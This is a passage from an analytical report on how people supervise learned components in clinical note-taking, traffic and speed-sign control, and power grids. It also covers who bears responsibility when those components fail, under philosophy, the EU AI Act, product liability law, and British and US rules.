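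According to *For the record*, omissions are particularly hard to catch because the doctor has to notice that something is missing. If a patient mentions an allergy and the draft leaves it out, no odd word on the page reminds the doctor of it.

Doctors who edit AI-drafted notes change clinical content more often than style. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 appointments. Clinicians most often changed orders for tests and procedures (40.0 per cent), symptoms (30.3 per cent) and prescriptions (27.3 per cent), and changed language style in 7.2 per cent. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that doctors often either edit heavily or use only the sections they consider reliable. Using only those sections is sensible oversight, provided the doctors have judged correctly which ones are reliable.

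Edits do not show how many errors the doctors missed. If a draft contains ten errors and a doctor corrects eight, the record contains eight corrections. To find the other two errors, someone has to compare the signed note with a recording of the appointment.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a two-month pilot in which the 31 physicians using an AI scribe rated 356 of its 7,545 notes for four kinds of error and scored the possible harm from 0 to 5. This is a practical way to find common problems, but the physicians could not report omissions they had not noticed.

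Checking also takes time, and estimates of how much vary widely. *For the record* gives an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft in a simulation. For a doctor with 20 patients a day, that is an hour and a half. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimated reading time for 248 real notes, based on their length, at only 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. Combining the two sources gives a rough comparison:

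| Work on the 248 notes | Time |
|---|---|
| Typing the final text by hand, at 52 words a minute | 17.4 hours |
| Reading every draft once | 3.1 hours |
| Typing the words that doctors added, at the same speed | 5.8 hours |
| Editing every draft, at the simulation's 4.5 minutes each | 18.6 hours |

If doctors read each draft once and add what is missing, they need about nine hours, roughly half the typing time. At the speed measured in the simulation, the scribe would save no time. The two studies used different notes, and typing speed leaves out the time a doctor spends thinking, so these figures are not enough to determine whether scribes save work. But they show that a forecast of time savings depends heavily on how carefully the forecaster expects people to check.

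Doctors in the emergency department added 18,140 words to the scribe's drafts and deleted 2,274. They deleted nothing from at least half of the notes. The scribe may have written few false statements, or doctors may have found it easier to add their own findings than to question a fluent sentence. Many of the additions were probably things that nobody had said aloud, such as examination results.

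A live transcript of an emergency call allows much less checking than any of this. The call handler has to act while the caller is still talking, so the best check is to repeat the address or symptoms back to the caller.

### Trust, upkeep and switching off

Signal engineers have long supervised automatic controllers, although most of the survey evidence concerns hand-written adaptive systems such as SCOOT. A survey for the US National Academies found that many agencies had bought adaptive control to save the work of updating timing plans, but the agencies said that skilled engineers still had to supervise the systems. They named training, hiring experts and keeping them as the most important ways to overcome institutional barriers.

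The reasons for installing a system may affect how well staff look after it later. Agencies in the National Academies survey ranked handling variation in traffic highest overall, but the reason most often ranked first, in seven deployments, was wanting to test a new method or be an early user of one. An engineer who enjoys experiments may give a new controller a lot of attention, which could disappear when the engineer changes jobs.

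People can switch off automatic systems because they conflict with other equipment or because they don't trust them. US DOT (2012) reports that some US agencies turned off adaptive signals after finding them incompatible with ramp metering, which uses lights to control how quickly cars join a motorway. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) argues that a building manager who does not trust a controller will disable it, however well it did in tests, but presents this as an argument about design rather than a survey finding.

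Bainbridge describes a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present. She links this to the importance of skill, because operators who keep in practice know they could take over, while pure monitoring is boring, carries heavy responsibility and lowers their status. Explaining the controller's decisions better might reduce distrust, but it would not resolve a conflict with ramp metering or make a night shift less boring. An agency should therefore record why staff switched a system off, as well as when.

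*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), the recent survey that deals most directly with trust, asked maritime professionals about an assistant for avoiding collisions. They valued its help with decisions and with keeping track of the situation, but worried about reliability, over-reliance and the loss of expertise, much as Bainbridge did. Their trust stayed about the same across the scenarios, while their ratings of the explanations varied more. If trust doesn't change with the situation, operators may be trusting the assistant too much in the scenarios that suit it least. The survey measured attitudes, though, and operators who worry about over-reliance may still rely on the assistant too much when they are busy.

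### How speed signs became an alarm in Nashville

Traffic centre staff use the I-24 signs to detect crashes, checking a camera when the signs change unexpectedly. Zhang and colleagues mention this habit to show how quickly the policy responds.

Checking a camera before acting on an alarm is a sensible use of the information. More than a third of the unexpected jams the team found were missing from the centre's database, so staff could probably use help finding them. The check also protects staff from errors of commission, because a false alarm takes up only a few seconds.

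The habit does not protect against errors of omission. If the policy fails to detect a jam, or the nearest radar sensor fails, neither drivers nor staff are alerted. Staff can still find a crash in other ways, but the more they rely on the signs, the less likely they are to search the cameras on their own.

Nobody designed the policy to help control-room staff notice crashes, so engineers are unlikely to test it for that. They might release a new version that lowers limits more gradually, which could be better for drivers but make a crash harder for staff to notice. The acceptance test for new versions already includes a checklist of responses, and the agency could add a test of whether staff would still notice past crashes from the signs. It could also keep a method of detecting crashes that does not depend on the same sensors.

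### What Traffic-R1's saved hours could mean

Zou and colleagues count a lighter workload for staff among the main benefits of Traffic-R1, their language model that drafts signal plans for ten Chinese junctions. They write in the abstract that the model halved operators' workload, but their detailed results show a fall of about 75 per cent, from more than two hours a day to more than half an hour. Average queues fell by 9.3 per cent in the same test, which alternated weekly between manual control and Traffic-R1 for six weeks and measured weekday evening peaks.

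If these hours cover all ten junctions, staff time fell from at least 12 minutes per junction a day to as little as 3. Much of the saving presumably comes from the model now doing the drafting, which would be a real gain. But experts still have to review each routine plan, and measuring staff time would count any time saved through less careful review as an equal improvement.

Zou and colleagues do not report how many drafts the experts corrected or rejected. If the experts rejected one in ten, the review clearly had an effect. If they corrected or rejected none, the result would be harder to interpret, because the drafts might all have been good or the experts might have stopped looking for faults.

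The test may also have hidden the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. Because the two methods alternated, the city's staff controlled the signals themselves every other week and stayed in practice. If the system were used permanently, staff would only review its plans, and after a few years the person approving them might never have written one.

The city could measure how well experts review draft plans by mixing in a few deliberately faulty ones and counting how many they catch. A test plan might give a busy school crossing too little time. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep people alert, because they will stop trusting it. The city should therefore tell staff about the exercise, keep it rare and make sure no test plan can be used on the street.

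### Explanations and confidence

Many developers offer explanations as the remedy for poor supervision. Control staff ask for them too, and Britain's grid engineers wanted them for reserve recommendations. Research is mixed on whether explanations improve decisions. *Trusting the Tool* cites findings that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system, and others that they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone.

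The two results are compatible. An explanation helps if it gives the supervisor something to check quickly. In one example, Traffic-R1 recommends a green light for the east–west road because 18 vehicles are queuing there and 13 more are approaching. Staff with a camera can confirm those numbers in seconds. An explanation stating only that the choice would significantly improve traffic conditions would have sounded reasonable for almost any signal phase.

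Explanations can also give people a false sense that they understand. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who got fluent help from a language model felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. Even a correct explanation may reduce vigilance, since in the study of railway signallers, those who understood the automation better also left it unmonitored more often.

Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. A grid engineer could write down a rough reserve figure, say 1,200 MW, before opening the model's forecast. If the model recommends 1,900 MW, the engineer has a reason to investigate. The extra time this takes would make it impractical for speed signs, but it suits decisions that staff make a few times a day and keeps them in practice.

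Grid operators could use old data to test explanations on their own staff. Engineers would choose the reserve for past days, some with a deliberately wrong recommendation, and half of the engineers would see the explanations. The testers would compare the chosen reserve with what the grid turned out to need and ask the engineers how confident they were. If the explanations made engineers more confident but no more accurate, they would be making supervision worse.

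## Who answers when a learned component fails

When a machine injures somebody, people usually hold its operator or its maker responsible. Learned components make this harder, because nobody wrote the rule that failed and the staff supervising the component may have had no time to check its output. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is to blame in such cases. The law mostly sets out who must keep records, report accidents and pay compensation.

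### Matthias's argument

The argument for a responsibility gap dates from 2004. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. Nobody has enough knowledge of a learning machine's behaviour, or enough control over it, to meet this condition.
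3. Learning machines can therefore do harm for which nobody is responsible.

Users of an ordinary machine can learn from its instructions what to expect, so control passes from the maker to them. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode.

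A learning machine has no complete description of this kind. One of Matthias's examples is a lift in a tall office building that uses reinforcement learning to adapt to its passengers. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the wait. A proof that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum does not rule out a long wait on a single trip. The lift also has to make mistakes to learn, since it can only find out that an action is bad by trying it.

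Matthias thinks society could avoid the gap only by giving up such machines, which he considers unrealistic.

### Is there really nobody with knowledge and control?

The second premise is weaker because it relies heavily on machines that keep learning in service, as the lift does. The speed-limit policy on Interstate 24 and a downloaded copy of Whisper have fixed weights, so their developers can test the exact model that will run, and an investigator can run the same model again after an accident.

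Matthias could reply that fixed weights do not make behaviour predictable, and he would be right. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and in simulation a signal policy that worked well in dry weather brought a junction almost to a standstill in rain. But people can be at fault even if they could not have predicted the particular failure. A developer who knows that detectors often break, and never tests the policy with a broken one, has been careless whatever the policy then does.

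People also control much of the system besides the weights. The lift's designers could have written a rule that sends a lift to any call older than three minutes, without knowing why the learned policy might ignore the 34th floor.

Another of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images. Its developers made it far more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. He argues that they did their best and so cannot fairly be blamed for false alarms, if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. But somebody decided how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found, much as grid staff decide how often reserve may fall short. We can ask that person to defend the ratio, even if nobody can explain a particular diagnosis.

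Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning of the dangers, though there may have been no safer kind to sell. He includes traffic control among the tasks that simple, verifiable algorithms cannot handle. SCOOT, MOVA and max-pressure are not all simple, but engineers wrote their rules, and SCOOT and MOVA have controlled real junctions for decades. If a city buys a learned controller instead, its residents can ask why it made that choice.

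Even when everyone tests sensibly and the guards work as intended, a learned component can probably still fail in a way that nobody had reason to expect. Hand-written software has such failures as well, although Matthias claims that errors in conventional programs are always the programmer's and can always be found and fixed. Amazon's engineers did find the timing error behind their 2025 outage, but only after an unlikely series of delays had exposed it, and even a careful programmer might have missed it.

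### Duties without foresight

One can also reject the first premise, because organisations often have duties that do not depend on foresight. A water company may have to pay for the damage from a burst main even if nobody could have known the pipe would fail that night. A road agency could accept the same kind of duty for its speed signs.

The best reply is that paying for an accident is different from being to blame for it. Matthias already allows for accidents that are nobody's fault, such as the loss of a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and notes that society spreads their cost through taxes and insurance. A rule that makes the agency pay would compensate an injured driver without identifying anyone who did wrong.

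This reply is sound, but it makes the gap much smaller. Matthias deliberately discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which hides that people may want different things after an accident: someone to blame, an explanation, compensation, or a repair that prevents the next crash. An agency can owe the last three even if none of its staff deserves blame. If it cannot explain what happened because it kept no records, that is a failure of its own, which it could easily have foreseen.

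### Many hands and the nearest operator

In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different obstacle to accountability in computing, the *problem of many hands*. Many people contribute to a computer system, and when it causes harm, often no single person's contribution is enough to explain it. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing safety hardware and the manufacturer's slow response to complaints all played a part.

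In Matthias's gap the necessary knowledge does not exist, whereas with many hands it may exist in pieces that nobody has put together. The two problems can easily occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who was responsible. Many hands has a more practical remedy, though, which is for organisations to agree in advance who checks what and write it down.

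The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that in practice blame falls on the nearest human operator, whom she calls a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. In both, automation had left the operators with little understanding of what was happening.

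A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 fits her claim fairly well. An Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency.

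The driver deserved some of the blame, since watching the road was her job, but the company had given her a task that people are known to do badly. Elish's argument is most persuasive when an organisation uses human supervision to justify a system but has never tested whether the supervisors can catch its mistakes.

### A crash under a wrongly raised limit

Suppose a motorway has speed signs set by a learned policy, like those on I-24. One company supplies the radar readings and another develops the policy. An integrator connects the policy to the signs and writes the guards. A road agency owns the system, and an operator monitors it from the agency's control room.

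At 7.30 one morning, traffic is moving at about 50 mph and the speed-limit sign before one sensor shows 50. The sensor then loses its signal. The supplier's software fills the gap with the usual speed for that place, 66 mph, and repeats it every 30 seconds. The policy raises the limit to 70. At 7.40 a queue reaches the sensor, but the sign stays at 70. At 7.46 a driver runs into the last car in the queue.

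| Party | What it could have known | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | its software replaces missing readings with typical ones | release notes, raw sensor data |
| Developer | training never included such readings | training settings, test reports |
| Integrator | every guard used the same reading as the policy | guard code, acceptance test |
| Road agency | this sensor had failed before | repair requests, minutes of the decision to switch on |
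| Operator | a camera showed the queue from 7.40 | alarm log, list of cameras viewed |

By the time of the crash, the software had sent about 32 identical readings in a row. A simple check that treated a sensor as faulty after ten identical readings would have triggered at about 7.35, five minutes before the queue arrived, and someone could have written it without understanding the network's weights.

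An investigator should first rerun the policy with the true speeds from a camera. If the policy then lowers the limit, the fault lies mainly in the data and the missing guard. If it still sets the limit at 70, the learned behaviour is at fault too. The investigator should then run the old hand-written rule on the faulty readings. That rule would probably have raised the limit as well, and if so, replacing it with a learned policy did not cause the crash.

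Who deserves the most blame depends on what the companies told each other. If the supplier explained in its release notes how the software fills gaps, the integrator should have allowed for it. If the supplier told no one, neither the integrator nor the developer could easily have known. The agency has less of an excuse if the same sensor had failed twice that month.

The operator had six minutes to notice one camera among many, while the sign made the road seem clear. Yet an inquiry with only the control-room recordings would find six minutes of inaction and very little about anyone else.

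### When the EU's AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including AI systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties and narrowed what counts as a safety component. Under its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience do not qualify.

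Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), an infrastructure system is high-risk only if a member state has identified the organisation using it as a critical entity under a separate directive. The full duties could therefore apply to a signal controller in one city but not to an identical one in another. Governments need not tell suppliers which organisations they have identified, so the Commission suggests that a supplier can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or that a buyer can require this in the contract without giving the reason.

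The draft also lists examples from roads and grids:

| Use | High-risk? | Main reason in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | yes | direct effect on road safety |
| Analysing traffic flow without changing anything directly | no | traffic systems can work without it |
| Real-time translation between control centre and drivers | yes | clear communication contributes to safety |
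| Finding anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | yes | it supports critical functions |
| Warning a control room of a likely power cut | no | one precaution among several, and an operator acts on it |
| Forecasting electricity demand | no | other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | no | no direct link to harm |

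The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which give these examples, state that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, before the Omnibus changed the definition. Legal 500 reported on 20 November that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version.

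### Borderline systems on roads and grids

The Commission's draft treats software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, which is in tension with the newer Omnibus. A company that trains and sells a learned controller only to shorten queues could argue that it falls under the Omnibus's exclusion for pure performance optimisation. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, written for the transport industry, draws attention to the same exclusion.

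The company could also point to separate hand-written checks that prevent conflicting green lights, because the draft considers backup systems that could prevent the harm. Those checks would not help a cyclist the cameras missed, so they should not settle the matter.

The draft's road examples do not include variable speed limits, but a European version of the I-24 signs would probably qualify if a critical entity ran it. The signs are meant to slow drivers before they reach a queue, and one term in the policy's training reward is called safety. A tool like Google's Green Light, which suggests signal timings for engineers to accept or reject, is closer to the traffic analysis that the draft excludes.

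The imbalance forecast is the most debatable grid example. The European Commission accepts that a faulty one could mislead the operator and the market, affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply, but classifies it as not high-risk. That classification is defensible where reserve covers forecast errors and staff can correct them, as they did in Québec. It is less convincing for a model that recommends how much reserve to hold, because reserve protects the grid when the other forecasts are wrong. The draft does not list such models. Britain's is outside the Act, but an operator in the EU could build a similar one.

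The anomaly examples are harder to reconcile. A tool that supports decisions about critical functions is high-risk, while one that finds anomalies for an operator to check is not, because it only enriches the operator's decisions. A provider could describe nearly the same software either way. According to Legal 500, however, the draft guidelines do not let a company rely on a disclaimer in its terms of use if its marketing promotes a high-risk use. Involving a person in the decision does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class either.

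Most computing infrastructure falls outside the draft's high-risk category. The draft excludes software that optimises a network or predicts its load, and tools used solely for cybersecurity, which probably include Cloudflare's bot detector. An outage like Cloudflare's could therefore affect a large part of the internet without involving a high-risk AI system. A speech translator linking a control centre with bus drivers serves far fewer people but could be high-risk, because the draft treats clear communication as part of public transport safety.

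### Emergency calls

Annex III has a separate entry for AI systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, or to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid and decide who gets help first. A program that listens to a call and rates it as urgent fits this description.

Software that only turns the call into text is a harder case. The provider might argue that the software doesn't classify anything, or that it performs only a *preparatory task*, which the Act exempts. The European Commission interprets this exemption narrowly. The output must carry very little risk for the assessment that follows, as with indexing or searching files, and a specific recommendation about the case never qualifies.

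If the recogniser drops "not" from "he is not breathing", a dispatcher who relies on the transcript may send help too late. The risk depends largely on whether the dispatcher also hears the caller. A transcript that a dispatcher uses to check an address is more plausibly preparatory than one that feeds straight into a triage program.

The provider makes this assessment itself, though the authorities can overrule it. The provider must document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, where a buyer can check whether a supplier has claimed the exemption.

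### Logs, oversight and serious incidents

The Act divides duties mainly between *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed and supply it under their own name, and *deployers*, who use it. Both definitions include public bodies (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so a road agency that has a policy built and puts it into service under its own name could be both.

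As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must both keep the logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not specify their exact contents for roads and grids. In the motorway example, a log of the displayed limits might seem to comply on a careless reading of the rule, yet omit the sensor values that explain those limits.

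Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Depending on the system, supervisors must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and must stay aware of automation bias. Deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are sensible, but training certificates alone would not show that staff can catch a faulty output.

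Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to health or property, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Providers must report them to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them, but within 10 days for a death and two days for such a disruption. Engineers usually restore power within hours or days, so an operator might argue that even a large blackout was reversible and so not reportable. A death during the blackout could still make it reportable, because the definition covers indirect harm.

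Legal 500 also reports that the Omnibus specifies what information, technical access and help an original provider owes a company that turns its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers of models, tools and components must have written agreements with the provider, and breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. Such an agreement could have required the radar company to explain how its software fills gaps, if the law counts its data feed as a component.

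A high-risk system already in service on 2 December 2027 comes under the new duties only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption is hard to apply to learned components, because retraining a policy every few months on new data may change its behaviour considerably while the design looks the same. Regulators will have to decide whether such retraining counts as a significant design change.

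Providers also lack most of the technical standards that would show them how to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to an October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). They had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

### Compensation without proof of fault

The AI Act does not give an injured driver a right to compensation, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can, for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product, whether the customer downloads it, uses it online or buys it inside a machine. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

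Under the directive, an injured person has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A product is *defective* if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the law requires. In deciding this, courts must also consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Such a product is similar to the lift in Matthias's example. Contrary to his view, the directive keeps a manufacturer that sells a machine able to change its own behaviour liable for defects that result.

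A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, though countries can limit this defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a manufacturer cannot rely on its own failure to test. In the motorway example, the defence would probably fail because engineers have long known that road sensors break.

A claimant can rarely obtain training records or sensor logs alone. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The directive then eases the burden of proof in several situations:

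- If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely.

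The defendant can rebut each presumption. Good records can therefore protect a careful company as well as help an injured person.

A claimant normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the party responsible, but the AI Act's minimum for keeping logs is six months. If the crash happened in March, an agency with no other reason to keep its logs could delete them in September, before the driver had thought of suing. Agencies should therefore save the records of every reported crash on a road with learned signs, even when the police blame a driver.

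The directive mainly targets manufacturers, including the makers of defective components, and it can treat a digital service such as a continuous supply of traffic data as a component. A road agency that only bought and ran the motorway system is not its manufacturer, so a claim against the agency would normally depend on national law rather than the directive.

The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, and harm to private property or data. Matthias's executive would receive nothing for the missed meeting. Someone whose speech was transcribed badly because of their accent would also receive nothing, since discrimination alone does not count as damage.

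### Rules for roads and grids in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States mostly regulate the service that a road or grid must provide, whatever software provides it.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | What it means for a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| US grid reliability standards | yes, with large fines | the grid must meet the same limits whatever produced the forecast |
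| US manual on road signs and signals | partly | its "standard" statements are mandatory and its "guidance" is not |
| British regulations on electricity quality | yes | frequency must normally stay within 1 per cent of 50 Hz |
| Ofgem's guidance on AI (2025) | no | good practice for energy companies, whose licences still bind them |
| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology (2025) | no | advice on testing, human oversight and safe failure |

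The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the American grid standards, and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. For example, an operator generally has 15 minutes to restore the balance between supply and demand after the sudden loss of a large power station. A bad forecast from a learned model does not excuse missing that limit. The standards also require certified staff in the main real-time control positions, so human oversight is mandatory whether or not the grid uses AI.

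Rules about results have the advantage that nobody has to decide whether a forecast is learned or whether it is a safety component. But they may reveal a problem only after the margin is gone. A faulty model can use up reserve for months, at extra cost, without breaking a frequency limit.

Many of the road manual's rules apply to individual signs, so engineers can enforce them with software guards. The I-24 team did this for the maximum drop in speed limit from one sign to the next. However, a sign can obey every such rule and still show 70 mph to drivers approaching a queue.

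Suing the agency over such a sign could be difficult in the United States. Many states protect public bodies from claims over policy choices, such as the decision to buy a learned controller, but offer less protection when staff fail to repair equipment they know is broken. So in the motorway example, the record of earlier sensor failures might matter more in court than anything about the network.

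The AI guidance from Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, creates no new duties, but Ofgem can still enforce a company's licence conditions. Cybersecurity agencies in several countries, including the United States, Britain and Australia, have issued joint guidance on AI in *operational technology*, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as valves and switches. Even voluntary guidance could matter after an accident, because a claimant's lawyer can ask why a company ignored advice it had evidently read.

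### Complaints over speech recognition

Some disputes over speech recognisers have reached regulators and courts, though not all are about accuracy. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and its partners filed a discrimination complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplies video interviews. They acted for a deaf Indigenous woman whom Intuit had turned down for a promotion. They argue that automatic speech recognition tends to work worse for deaf and non-white speakers, and that Intuit refused her request for human captioning.

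Both companies disputed the claims, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment for the job. If that is correct, much of the research on unequal error rates would be irrelevant to the case, though the refusal of captions might still matter. Audits can show that recognisers often make more errors for a group, but a complainant also has to show what software processed her interview and whether it affected the result.

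Other cases concern consent. In *Ambriz v. Google*, callers to companies such as Verizon say that Google's call-centre software listened to and transcribed their calls without permission, in breach of California's wiretapping law. In February 2025, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed, partly because the callers alleged that Google could use the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

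In a lawsuit filed in November 2025 against Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, a patient alleges that an AI scribe recorded his appointment without his permission and that his medical notes falsely stated that he had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. If he is right, the false statement could have come from the language model, a template or a member of staff. The recording, the scribe's first draft and the edit history would show which.

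Claims over consent are easier to bring than claims over errors. A caller can often prove that a company recorded a call, but a patient harmed by a false sentence in a medical note may never see the note.
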